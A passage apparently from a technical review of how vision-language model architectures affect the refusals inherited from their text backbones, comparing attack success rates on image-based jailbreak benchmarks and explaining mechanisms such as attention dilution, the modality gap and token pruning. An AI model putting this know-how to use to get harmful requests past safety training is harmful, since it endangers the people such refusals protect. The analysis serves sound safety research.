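In both designs a frozen backbone keeps its refusals on text-only requests, but that guarantee ends as soon as an image is present. In an attention layer, each text position gathers information from the positions before it. With an image at the front of the sequence, the result at text position t is

oₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ V xᵢ + Σₛ aₜₛ V xₛ

where i runs over the image positions, s runs over the text up to t, and the x are the vectors that the layer receives. The weights a add up to 1 across both sums, so attention to the image comes at the expense of attention to the words. If 40% of the weight in the first layer goes to the image, every word in the request contributes 40% less than it would have without the picture. The vectors at the text positions then carry image information into the second layer, which computes its own attention weights from these altered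 vectors, and the same happens at every later layer. The weights are still those of the aligned backbone, but alignment training only tested and corrected them on sequences of text.

The vectors from InstructBLIP's connector can change how a frozen model answers, as with GLM-5.2's missing reasoning. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks whether a picture is unusual and requests a detailed explanation, but the model replies only "yes". Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to ambiguous prompts in the training data and partly to training only the query transformer, so that its output vectors must control the length of the frozen model's answers.

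*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studied refusal using activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another run and records how the behaviour changes. The projector influenced refusal more than any other single component, with a mean recovery of 0.461. This is partly expected, because everything the backbone receives from the image passes through the projector.

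### Refusal in LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP

*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* provides the most useful comparison of the older models. It tested several of them on the same 750 harmful requests from the HADES benchmark and judged the answers with the same classifier, Beaver-dam-7B. The requests were paired with photographs from the web, generated images, or images optimised to provoke harmful answers. LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V have the same architecture but different training data, while MiniGPT-4 uses a query transformer.

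| Model | Web photographs | Generated images | Optimised images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained with LoRA | 68.3 | 68.1 | 59.1 | 65.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 47.2 | 62.3 | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 59.5 | 54.4 |

The figures are attack success rates in per cent. Vicuna-7B, the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, scored 26.1% on the text alone.

All three models gave harmful answers far more often than Vicuna, but the type of connector doesn't predict how they rank. The two models with projection adapters are 18 points apart, and the model with a query transformer falls between them. Training data probably explains much of the difference between LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, although the researchers also trained ShareGPT4V on only a quarter of its usual data.

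LLaVA-1.5's rise from 26.1% to 65.2% combines text-side and image-side loss, because visual instruction tuning changed Vicuna's weights. MiniGPT-4's original recipe never updates the language model, so if the researchers used that recipe, its harmful answers reflect the backbone's own behaviour and image-side loss. MiniGPT-4's result may also make it look safer than it is, since it could not follow the instructions in MM-SafetyBench or FigStep at all.

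The InstructBLIP paper tests the model on captioning, question answering and classification. None of these tasks measures refusal, so the results don't show how the model responds to harmful requests with images.

### Recent models with projection adapters

Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 still feed projected image vectors into the input sequence, but they refuse much more often than LLaVA-1.5 did. In these models, the typed text strongly influences refusal. Li and colleagues' study of safety neurons paired harmful and harmless questions with different kinds of image and found that refusal depended mainly on the question. When a harmful image made Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer a request it had refused as text, about half of the answers explicitly referred to the image. The image may have given the request a context that seemed harmless.

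*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports a similar dependence on wording. On MM-SafetyBench, a neutral prompt lowered the refusal rate of all five models tested (Gemma 3, InternVL 3.5, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Molmo2).

Models also respond differently depending on whether an image shows harm as a picture or as written text. Li and colleagues tested recent models by pairing a neutral typed request with either a harmful picture or an image of harmful text. Depending on the model, the refusal rate was 10% to 93% for pictures and 61% to 100% for images of text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the pictures and 89.2% of the images of text. LLaVA-1.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving far more harmful answers to written phrases than to generated pictures.

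Li and colleagues suggest that recent models read the words in an image and that this reactivates the refusals they learned from text. That can't be the whole explanation, because LLaVA-1.5 also understood the phrases in images well enough to give harmful answers. Later models may have had safety training on images of text, or their longer training on documents may have brought the vectors for words in images closer to those for typed words. The published refusal rates don't distinguish between these possibilities.

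Even when the image contains written words, models refuse harmful requests less reliably than when the requests are typed. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) tested reasoning models on about 100 FigStep requests, with the harmful content either typed or shown in the image, and included a short safety instruction. Moving the content into the image raised the attack success rate from 2.0% to 21.0% for MiMo-VL-7B-RL and from 25.3% to 39.2% for R1-OneVision. With so few requests, the increase for R1-OneVision is only just large enough to rule out chance, but the increase for MiMo-VL is much clearer.

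### Does distance from text cause the loss?

If unfamiliar vectors weaken refusal, models whose image vectors lie further from their text vectors should give more harmful answers. The study that produced the HADES figures tested this with a measure called the modality integration rate:

MIR = log Σₖ FID(image vectors at layer k, text vectors at layer k)

FID is the Fréchet distance, which compares the averages of two sets of vectors and their spread around those averages. Before computing it, the researchers rescaled the vectors so that text vectors had an average length of 1 at each layer, and removed outliers. They measured the gap on 100 pairs of images and prompts, once after connector training and again after visual instruction tuning. They measured harmful answers only on the finished model.

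A larger gap was correlated with more harmful answers, at 0.78 for the gap after connector training and 0.71 for the gap after instruction tuning. The two gaps were correlated with each other at 0.93, which suggests that instruction tuning mostly preserves the gap that connector training creates.

These correlations are high but rest on only five or six checkpoints, most of them versions of LLaVA-1.5. With six points, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The points also aren't independent, because the two 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 share the same connector training, as do the two 13-billion-parameter versions. The larger models also had the smaller gap (2.69 against 3.35), so backbone size could explain part of the pattern.

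The researchers then changed the gap directly, which is better evidence. They added a penalty to connector training:

total loss = caption loss + α · average of ‖hᵢ − eⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is an image vector, eⱼ is the embedding of a text token from the same example, and the average covers every pair of hᵢ and eⱼ. The factor α keeps the penalty about as large as the caption loss at the start of training. Without the penalty, image vectors in LLaVA-1.5 were more than 30 times as far from text embeddings as text embeddings were from one another.

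With the penalty, the average attack success rate on the three HADES sets fell from 65.2% to 54.4% for LLaVA-1.5, from 47.0% to 33.4% for ShareGPT4V and from 54.4% to 30.1% for MiniGPT-4. On web photographs, the penalty lowered LLaVA-1.5's rate from 68.3% to 52.0% when applied to the input vectors during connector training, but only to about 63% when applied to deeper layers and to 67% when applied during instruction tuning. None of this training used safety data, so the improvement is unlikely to come from newly taught refusals.

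Yet reducing the distance recovered only about 15% of the loss. Across the study's seven tests, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, while text-only Vicuna scored 12.4%. The change made almost no difference on FigStep (59.0% to 58.8%), where the harmful instruction is written in the image. It also slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's average score on visual benchmarks, from 49.6 to 48.5.

MiniGPT-4's large improvement should also be interpreted with caution. Much of it came from the optimised images, on which its rate fell from 59.5% to 14.8%. If the penalty had only restored the refusals of the Vicuna backbone, the rate should have fallen only to about Vicuna's 26.1% on plain text. Another possible explanation is that images optimised against one connector work less well on another.

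*ETA* (2024) went further, replacing each image vector with the nearest text embedding, and reported a 7% reduction in harmful answers. The paper treats this as direct evidence that vectors far from text bypass refusal. But if the nearest word has a similarity of only about 0.1, the replacement also removes much of the image's content, which could reduce harmful answers by itself. The penalty is a cleaner test because visual ability stayed nearly the same. Its results support the view that distance is one cause of image-side loss in these older models, though probably not the main one. Later methods apply the same idea by using text to guide connector training.

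### Do fewer image vectors make a model safer?

A query transformer gives the backbone far fewer unfamiliar vectors than a projection adapter does, which might make it safer. *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this. They compared ways of reducing LLaVA-1.5-7B's 576 image vectors, averaging the attack success rate over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV, a third set of harmful requests with images.

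| Method | Image vectors left | Attack success rate (%) | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reduction | 576 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random removal | 144 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| Removal of the least important vectors (six methods) | 144 | 59.8 to 63.2 | 61.1 to 64.3 |
| Learned queries, LLaVA-MQT | about 4 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Learned queries, LLaVA-Mini | about 1 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

Removing three quarters of the vectors at random made almost no difference, but removing the same number by importance made the model less safe, with little change in its visual ability. So the number of vectors doesn't determine refusal, at least over this range.

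Wang and colleagues attribute the increase to attention. Methods that rank vectors by importance tend to discard the background, and since attention weights must sum to 1, more weight then falls on the remaining objects, including the harmful ones. On MM-SafetyBench, the attack success rate rose from 59.4% to 65.9% when they removed the background of the image and fell to 50.0% when they removed the foreground. In a model with 144 vectors left, concentrating attention more also raised the rate, from 58% to 65%.

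However, the concentration of attention doesn't explain all the differences between the six methods. FitPrune and FasterVLM had almost identical attack success rates (63.1% and 63.2%), although FitPrune concentrated attention much more.

Removing almost all of the vectors does lower the attack success rate. When Wang and colleagues discarded 99% of them at random, the rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 59.4% to 34.9%. But they also found that visual ability collapses once more than about 95% of the vectors are gone, so these models are safer mostly because they can no longer understand the images. Part of LLaVA-MQT's improvement may have the same cause, since its visual ability fell by 7 points.

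LLaVA-Mini is the strongest case for compression, because it gave far fewer harmful answers and kept its visual ability. Wang and colleagues attribute this to learned queries that blend harmful and harmless parts of the image, so that no harmful object dominates. But these queries have to be trained, so LLaVA-Mini is a separately trained model, whereas the removal methods leave LLaVA-1.5's weights unchanged. The 22-point difference could therefore come from its training as easily as from its compression. MiniGPT-4 was also no safer than ShareGPT4V, although it uses 32 vectors and ShareGPT4V uses 576.

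A fairer test would vary the number of vectors within one trained model and compare refusal only on images the model still describes correctly. LLaVA-MQT is well suited to this because the same weights can run with different numbers of queries.

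## Cross-attention layers

Gated cross-attention feeds image information into the backbone through added layers rather than placing image vectors in its input sequence. When a request has no image, the software can skip these layers and run the original language model.

### How text positions read an image

The design comes from Flamingo, which Alayrac and colleagues built on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model without alignment training. When text reaches one of the added layers, each position t has a vector yₜ from the backbone's earlier layers. The new layer computes a query from yₜ, and a key and a value from each image vector xᵢ:

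qₜ = Q yₜ,  kᵢ = K xᵢ,  vᵢ = V xᵢ

Q, K and V are trained matrices. The match between query and key sets how much position t takes from image vector i:

wₜᵢ = exp(qₜ · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(qₜ · kⱼ / √d)

cₜ = O Σᵢ wₜᵢ vᵢ

Here d is the length of the query, O is another trained matrix, and cₜ is the attention output for position t. The weights w add up to 1 over the image vectors alone, so the picture doesn't compete with the words for attention as it does with a projection adapter. The backbone's own attention layers still divide their attention among words only, and the new layer adds the image information afterwards:

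yₜ′ = yₜ + tanh(a) · cₜ

The gate a is one learned number per layer, and tanh(a) lies between −1 and 1. Suppose one entry of yₜ is 1.00 and the matching entry of cₜ is 0.60. At a = 0, tanh(a) is 0 and the entry stays at 1.00. At a = 0.5, tanh(a) is about 0.46 and the entry becomes 1.28.

A feed-forward network with its own gate follows and changes the text vector in the same way. Both gates start at zero, but training can still begin because the gradient for a depends on cₜ, which isn't zero. The layer's other weights start to learn once the gate has moved away from zero. When Alayrac and colleagues removed the gating from a 3-billion-parameter Flamingo, its overall score on five visual benchmarks fell from 70.7 to 66.5 and training became less stable.

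### Why text-only answers stay the same

The zero gates preserve the backbone's behaviour only at the start of training. In the finished model the gates are open, so the model is guaranteed to match the original backbone on text-only input only if the backbone's weights have never changed and the software skips the added layers when there is no image.

If both hold, the request passes through the same layers with the same weights as in the original model, so the probabilities for the first token of the answer are the same. The same is true for each later token, given the same preceding tokens. The finished model therefore keeps every text-only refusal, over-refusal and harmful answer that the backbone would have given.

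vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, shows how this works in practice for Llama 3.2 Vision. If no request in a batch has an image, the program skips the cross-attention layers. If some do, it runs the layers for the whole batch but multiplies their contribution to the text-only requests by zero. It does so twice per layer, once for the attention output and once for the feed-forward output. The second multiplication matters because the feed-forward network reads the text vector itself and would alter it even with no image to attend to. A developer who writes new inference code and blanks out only the attention would lose the guarantee without changing a single weight.

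The prompts must also match. A Hugging Face user who extracted the text-only part of Llama 3.2 11B Vision noticed that the original chat template inserts the current date. Two models with identical weights can give different answers if only one prompt includes the date. With matched prompts and no random sampling, the backbone and the finished model should agree token for token, apart from rare differences due to numerical rounding. This test takes little compute and is more sensitive than comparing refusal rates.

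A conversation is text-only only if none of its messages contains an image. In Flamingo, each text position attends directly to the most recent image before it and depends on earlier images through the backbone's self-attention. A holiday photograph in the first message can therefore affect the answer to a harmful request ten messages later.

A projection adapter on a frozen backbone gives the same guarantee, but cross-attention makes freezing more attractive because the added layers have far more capacity to learn. In Flamingo, freezing even improved the visual results. When Alayrac and colleagues also trained the language model's weights, the overall score fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which they attribute to the model forgetting its earlier training. Freezing also worked better than training those weights with the original text data mixed back in. These were short training runs on a small model,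 and all of the benchmarks were visual, so they inferred the forgetting from weaker answers about images and videos.

### What an image changes

Once an image is present, the added layers alter the activations on which refusal depends. Researchers can compare a model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to find a refusal direction, along which refusal rises or falls. If r is that direction, the gated update changes the refusal signal at position t like this:

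r · yₜ′ = r · yₜ + tanh(a) (r · cₜ)

In another invented example, a harmful request gives a signal of 2.0, and the attention output contributes −1.5 along the same direction. With a = 0.5, one added layer lowers the signal to 1.31. Three such layers would lower it to about −0.08 if nothing else changed, and the model might then answer. The product r · cₜ could also be positive, and the image would then make refusal more likely. Training on captions doesn't directly push the product either way, because captions contain no requests to refuse.

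Small effects can build up because the image enters again at every added layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training became numerically unstable after Meta added the image encoder, most likely because tiny errors in an image's representation entered through all the cross-attention layers and compounded. An image's influence on refusal could plausibly accumulate in the same way, although Meta does not report measuring this.

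In a cross-attention design, the backbone's first few layers process the words before any image information arrives, exactly as they would in a text-only request, whereas a projection adapter lets text positions attend to the image from the first layer. If the model detects harmful wording in those early layers, cross-attention should protect that step for typed requests. It would not help when the harm is in the image, because the text then contains nothing harmful to detect.

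### IDEFICS: the same layers without the guarantee

Hugging Face released IDEFICS, its reproduction of Flamingo, in 2023. For the base versions, the developers froze the language model and trained the new layers. For the instruction-tuned versions, they then unfroze the whole model, including the language model. These versions still have the gated layers, but skipping them no longer guarantees the original model's behavior on text-only inputs, because the language model's weights have changed.

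The largest IDEFICS had little alignment to lose because its backbone, LLaMA-65B, had only been pre-trained. The low rate of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench came mostly from irrelevant replies, so IDEFICS provides almost no evidence about how well cross-attention preserves refusal.

### How Meta trained Llama 3.2 Vision

Llama 3.2 Vision is much more informative because its backbone, Llama 3.1, had extensive alignment training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes the training of a version still under development in July 2024.

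| Stage | Language model | Vision encoder | Cross-attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on about 6 billion image-text pairs | Pre-trained weights, frozen | Trained | Trained |
| Annealing on about 500 million images at higher resolution | Pre-trained weights, frozen | Trained | Trained |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned weights, frozen | Trained | Trained |
| Preference training (DPO) | Not among the weights trained | Not specified | Trained |

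The change between the second and third rows is unusual. Meta trained the cross-attention layers on a language model that had no alignment, then replaced that model's weights with the instruction-tuned ones and continued training. The new weights were already aligned when Meta swapped them in, and training on images never altered them. But the cross-attention layers were trained almost entirely with a model that had no trained refusals, so for most of that training they had no refusal behaviour to disturb or preserve.

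Meta's technical report lists the text-only guarantee among the design's advantages. *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta's announcement of the released models, makes the same point, saying that the developers deliberately did not update the language model's parameters during adapter training, which kept its text abilities intact and made the vision models a "drop-in replacement" for Llama 3.1. Neither document specifically mentions refusals, but the guarantee includes them because it covers all text-only outputs.

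Outside evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The Hugging Face user removed the cross-attention layers from the 11-billion-parameter model, dropped eight extra entries from its embedding table, and loaded the remaining 8.03 billion parameters into the structure of Llama 3.1 8B. Every parameter name matched, which shows that the two models have the same parts but not that their weights are equal. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, gives text-only scores of 73.0 on the knowledge test MMLU and 51.9 on the mathematics test MATH, the same as Meta had published for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Anyone with both sets of weights can check whether they are equal by subtracting one from the other.

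The guarantee can also disappear after release, because many developers fine-tune Llama 3.2 Vision on their own data. In PyTorch's fine-tuning library, the default settings for *llama3_2_vision_11b* keep the language model frozen and train the vision encoder and the cross-attention layers. A developer who also trains the language model has to measure text-side loss again.

### What safety training Meta added

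In the July 2024 version, the safety measures for images mostly applied to the training data. Meta scanned the training images for child sexual abuse material, removed sexual and violent content, and blurred faces. The fine-tuning data covered question answering, captions, conversations and documents, and the technical report doesn't mention examples of refusing harmful requests about images. The preference data was meant to improve accuracy. Human annotators corrected mistakes in preferred answers, and a language model inserted subtle errors into good answers to create bad ones.

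The released version had more safety training. According to Meta's announcement, post-training included safety mitigation data. The model card describes human-written and synthetic examples, with both borderline and adversarial prompts, and efforts to improve the tone of refusals and avoid refusing harmless requests. If the language model stayed frozen, this training could only affect conversations that contain an image.

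Some of the resulting refusals can't have been inherited from the language model. Meta took specific measures to keep the models from identifying people in photographs, a request that a text-only model never receives in that form. An evaluator who counts such refusals as inherited would overstate how much alignment came from the backbone.

The model card also reports that the two pre-training stages of the 11-billion-parameter model took 245,000 GPU hours, while supervised fine-tuning and preference training together took 1,120, less than half a percent of the total. Safety examples accounted for some fraction of those 1,120 hours. They may still have had a substantial effect, since a small amount of fine-tuning can change refusal a great deal, but Meta doesn't say how many of the examples included images and publishes no refusal rates.

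### Refusal with and without an image

In the MMAligner study, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B refused 76.23% of typed requests and 49.28% of requests with an image. The study did not test any backbones, but this model's architecture makes it possible to infer its backbone's refusal rate. If the language model's weights are unchanged and the prompts match, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct would also have refused 76.23% of the typed requests. In that case, the text-side loss is zero and the whole 27-point drop is image-side loss.

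Freezing the language model did not obviously reduce the loss of refusals. Llama 3.2 Vision kept 65% of its text-only refusals when an image was present, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which uses a projection adapter and a retrained language model, kept 61%. The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, especially since the study's figures vary between experiments and the two models had different safety training.

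Moral choices shift as well as refusals. *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the 90-billion-parameter version on the same moral dilemmas as text and as images. With text, the model's willingness to act rose from 0.1 to 0.6 as the number of lives saved increased, but with images it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35.

The 49.28% is harder to interpret than the 76.23% because it combines refusals that come from Llama 3.1's alignment, which still partly works when an image is present, with refusals that come from the safety data Meta added later.

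An evaluator could estimate the proportions by repeating Meta's swap. Meta released both pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of the vision model. Joining the pre-trained version's vision encoder and cross-attention layers to the instruction-tuned language model would give a hybrid with aligned text weights and no post-training on images. Its refusals on image requests would have to come from the backbone, so comparing it with the released instruction-tuned model would help estimate what post-training added or removed. The evaluator would also need to check the hybrid's answers to harmless questions, because it might describe images poorly or ignore instructions about them.

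### CogVLM's separate weights for image positions

CogVLM, which Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University released in 2023, protects the text path in a different way. It puts image vectors in the input sequence, as a projection adapter does, but gives every layer of the language model a second set of weights for them. For a position i with vector zᵢ, the key is

kᵢ = K_text zᵢ if position i holds text

kᵢ = K_image zᵢ if position i holds part of an image

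Queries, values and the feed-forward network follow the same rule. The developers copied the image weights from the backbone, Vicuna-7B, and trained the copies while keeping the text weights frozen. A text-only request contains no image positions, so it never uses the copies and the output is the same as Vicuna's. This holds without the inference software having to skip layers or handle any other special case.

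This arrangement gives image vectors weights suited to them, so the network no longer has to process pictures with matrices trained only on text. It does less to protect the processing of the words, because a picture still draws attention away from the request, as it does with a projection adapter. The picture's contribution also comes from weights changed by training on images, so alignment can still be lost on the image side.

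The second set of weights nearly doubles the language model's size in memory, but each position uses only one set, so computation per position barely changes. As with IDEFICS, the guarantee applies only to versions whose text weights stayed frozen through instruction tuning, so each release needs to be checked.

### Why many later models chose projection

Cross-attention takes less computation to run than a projection adapter. In Meta's training data, an image averaged 2,308 vectors and its accompanying text 192 tokens. A projection adapter would pass all 2,500 through every layer of the language model, while cross-attention passes only the text tokens through every layer and uses the image vectors only at the added layers. Meta gave this as one of its reasons for choosing cross-attention.

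The added layers also make the model larger and complicate training. For Llama 3 405B, they were about a quarter of the size of the language model, whereas LLaVA-1.5's projection adapter is a fraction of a percent of the size of its backbone. Meta's engineers had to group layers so that each stage of the processing pipeline held four backbone layers and one cross-attention layer, keep a copy of the image encoder at every stage, and use higher numerical precision for part of the calculation to stop instabilities. Flamingo's developers found that adding a new layer at every fourth block instead of every block made training 66% faster and lowered the overall score by only 1.9 points, so they used that spacing in the 9-billion-parameter model and wider spacing in the largest.

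Developers probably moved away from cross-attention more for visual accuracy than for engineering reasons. In the comparison by Laurençon and colleagues at Hugging Face, cross-attention lost its lead once training could adapt the pre-trained networks. Their next model, Idefics2, dropped cross-attention. Dai and colleagues trained both designs for NVLM and found that cross-attention handled high-resolution images more efficiently, while the projection design read text in images more accurately. Meta also dropped cross-attention in Llama 4, released in 2025, which processes image and text tokens together in one backbone.

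Laurençon and colleagues found that projection outperformed cross-attention only when training altered the language model, which also gives up the text-only guarantee. Developers who follow the visual benchmarks will therefore tend to choose projection and unfreeze the backbone together, and those benchmarks don't measure whether the model loses any of its inherited refusals.

Comparisons between finished models add little to this. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tested three models on simple questions about scatter plots. Llama 3.2 Vision answered 55% correctly, against 55.7% for LLaVA-OneVision and 69.3% for InternVL3, which both put image vectors in the input sequence. All three counted a single point perfectly and failed every time with sixteen. The models also differ in vision encoder,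 backbone and training data, and the near-tie between Llama 3.2 Vision and LLaVA-OneVision suggests that these differences matter at least as much as the method of feeding in the image.

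## Images as tokens in a shared vocabulary

Projection adapters, query transformers and cross-attention layers all give the backbone continuous vectors, whose entries can take any value. Early-fusion tokenisation instead turns a picture into a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, the same form a sentence takes. If refusal weakens because images arrive in an unfamiliar form, giving them the same form as text might help preserve it.

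### From patch to token

Vector quantisation turns a continuous vector into a token. An encoder produces a vector z for each small region of the image. The tokeniser compares z with every entry c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on in a codebook, a list of vectors learned beforehand, and keeps only the number of the nearest one:

k = argminⱼ ‖z − cⱼ‖²

In this invented example the vectors have two entries each and the codebook has four codes.

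| Code | Codebook vector | Squared distance from region A (0.9, 0.2) | Squared distance from region B (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 0.65 | 0.40 |

Both regions become code 1, and the language model can't tell from that token that they were different.

The code is then assigned an entry in the language model's vocabulary. The vocabulary of Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss research institutions, has 131,072 text tokens, followed by 200 reserved entries and 131,072 image codes (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *Apertus 1.5*). With codes and entries both numbered from zero, image code 1 is entry 131,273. The language model looks up an embedding for that entry, as it would for a word, and never receives z itself.

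Chameleon represents an image of 512 by 512 pixels as a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) describes these before quantisation as 1,024 vectors of 256 numbers each. The codebook has 8,192 entries, so each token carries at most 13 bits (2¹³ = 8,192). The tokens for the whole image therefore fit into 1,664 bytes, compared with 786,432 bytes for the uncompressed pixels.

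Converting an image to tokens can lose details that matter for safety. Apertus 1.5 uses the tokeniser from an earlier model, Emu3.5. Xu and colleagues tested this tokeniser by converting images to tokens and back, and found it weakest on fine detail, particularly text. A harmful instruction in small print might therefore never reach the language model, as with a query transformer.

Tokenisers also differ in what their codes represent. Emu3.5's tokeniser was trained only to reconstruct pixels, so its codes describe how a region looks rather than what it depicts. Xu and colleagues say that, to a language model, a tokenised image is like "a text document in a language it has not seen before". The model has to learn from its own training that certain combinations of codes depict a weapon, and these combinations have no prior connection to the typed words it may have learned to refuse.

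Tar, a model from Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision as a Dialect*, tries to provide such a connection. Its codebook is

C = EW

where E contains the embeddings of 65,536 tokens from the language model Qwen2.5, and W is a trained matrix. Every image code is therefore a transformed word embedding. But the transformation can move it a long way. If W turned every vector by a right angle, each code would have a cosine of 0 with the word it came from. The tokeniser's training rewards it for reproducing the output of a vision encoder, and no part of the loss requires a patch of fur to receive the code made from "fur".

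### Which models had alignment to lose

Like Chameleon, Emu3 has no earlier text-only version to compare it with, because its developers trained it from scratch on text, images and video together.

Other developers convert an existing language model. They add a row to its embedding table for each image code, keep the old rows and all the layers, and continue training on sequences that mix text and image tokens. This conversion can weaken a model's alignment only if the model was aligned beforehand. Xu and colleagues started from the pre-trained Apertus 1.0 models and did the alignment training after adding images, so Apertus 1.5 had no trained refusals to lose in the conversion. Han and colleagues built Tar from Qwen2.5-Instruct, which was already aligned, and updated all of its weights in both stages of training, so Tar could have lost some of that alignment.

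A developer could train only the new rows and freeze the rest of the language model, though neither Tar nor Apertus 1.5 does this. Text-only answers would then stay the same, provided the software also prevents the model from generating image tokens.

### Text-side loss on a shared backbone

The most useful evidence comes from *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models on 2,939 harmful requests. Its benchmark, Uni-SafeBench, has seven tasks: writing harmful text, generating harmful images, editing images harmfully, and four kinds of question about images. Nine of the 16 models are open "unified" models, which combine image understanding with image generation.

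Among unified models, Chameleon, Emu3 and both sizes of Tar read images as discrete tokens. Bagel, Show-o2, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow and Harmon read images as continuous vectors and are unified only in that they also generate images. An and colleagues mark Janus-Pro as discrete, while Han and colleagues describe it as continuous. They probably disagree because Janus-Pro uses one encoder to understand images and a separate set of discrete codes to generate them.

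Five of the unified models have an aligned Qwen2.5 model as their listed backbone. Peng and colleagues gave the backbones and the unified models the same 630 harmful requests as plain text, which directly tests for loss of alignment on text. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, counted an answer as safe if it was harmless both in itself and as a response to the request, so safe answers include harmless replies as well as refusals.

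| Unified model | Backbone | How it reads images | Backbone safe (%) | Unified model safe (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o2 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Continuous vectors | 98.1 | 89.4 | 8.7 |
| Tar-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Discrete tokens | 98.1 | 66.0 | 32.1 |
| Bagel | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Continuous vectors | 98.1 | 51.4 | 46.7 |
| Tar-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Discrete tokens | 96.5 | 87.6 | 8.9 |
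| Harmon | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Continuous vectors | 96.5 | 79.7 | 16.8 |

All five models became less safe on text, but the way they read images doesn't predict by how much. Tar-7B's loss falls between those of two models that use continuous vectors. The two Tar models have the same kind of tokeniser and follow the same published recipe, yet the larger one lost more than three times as much. These gaps are too large to come from the choice of judge, since using a much larger judge model changed the rates of harmful answers for Qwen2.5-7B, Tar-7B and Bagel by at most 5.4 points and left their order the same.

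A general decline in ability doesn't explain the pattern either. On the knowledge test MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 74.1%, Bagel 66.7% and Show-o2 49.9%. Bagel lost almost half of its backbone's safety despite keeping most of its knowledge, while Show-o2 lost much more knowledge but kept most of its safety. Some of Show-o2's answers may have counted as safe only because the model was too weak to write sufficiently harmful ones.

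Peng and colleagues attribute the falls to "unification", their term for the whole conversion process, including new data, new objectives and changed weights. They say that unified models generally receive no safety training afterwards. Learning to generate images may therefore not contribute to the falls. LLaMA-2 Chat lost much of its refusal behaviour through visual instruction tuning, without learning to generate images. Tar's fine-tuning also includes the same LLaVA-1.5 instruction data that many ordinary vision-language models use. To isolate the effect of generation, a developer would have to convert the same backbone twice, once with image generation and once without, and keep the remaining data the same.

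The results are also mixed when the harm is in the image. On 467 requests that paired a harmful image with a harmless question, Tar-7B, which uses discrete tokens, gave safe answers to 67.9% and Show-o2 to 60.4%. With the smaller backbone, however, Tar-1.5B did much worse than Harmon (43.9% versus 60.2%). A codebook made from word embeddings therefore doesn't reliably extend refusal to images.

### The first token of the answer

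A refusal usually begins with recognisable words such as "I'm sorry", so the probabilities for the first token show how ready a model is to refuse before it has written anything. Peng and colleagues measured them on 630 harmful text prompts. One of their measures is entropy:

H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

where the sum covers every possible first token w. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of its next token and rises as the probability spreads out. They also measured how much probability falls on refusal tokens, and a refusal margin that is positive when refusal tokens are ahead of the alternatives.

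| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B | Tar-7B | Bagel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.097 | 0.537 | 2.880 |
| Probability of the likeliest token (%) | 97.1 | 85.7 | 28.7 |
| Probability on refusal tokens (%) | 94.2 | 17.3 | 0.002 |
| Refusal margin | +7.5 | −6.4 | −11.9 |

If the entropy uses natural logarithms, Bagel's value is equivalent to choosing among about 18 equally likely tokens. Peng and colleagues suggest that unification creates a conflict between the precision needed for refusal and the variety needed for generation, which flattens the distribution. This explanation fits Bagel better than Tar, because Tar-7B still puts 85.7% of its probability on a single token. On most prompts, one first token therefore seems much more likely than the others, and Tar-7B's responses seldom begin with a refusal.

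The first token is a useful warning sign, but it can't replace reading the answers. Bagel puts almost no first-token probability on refusal tokens, yet 51.4% of its answers to harmful text requests were safe. Some may decline in words that the measure doesn't include, and others may be too vague to do harm. Qwen2.5-7B put 94.2% of its first-token probability on refusal tokens, but the judge labelled only 27.3% of its answers as explicit refusals. Either the judge labelled many refusals as "safe", or the list of refusal tokens includes words that also begin other answers. The benchmark's refusal rates are therefore much less trustworthy than its safety rates.

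A shared vocabulary can also interfere with text in a way that a projection adapter can't. If s is the score the model gives each token, the probability of a text token w is

p(w) = exp(s_w) / (Σ exp(s_v) over text tokens + Σ exp(s_u) over image tokens)

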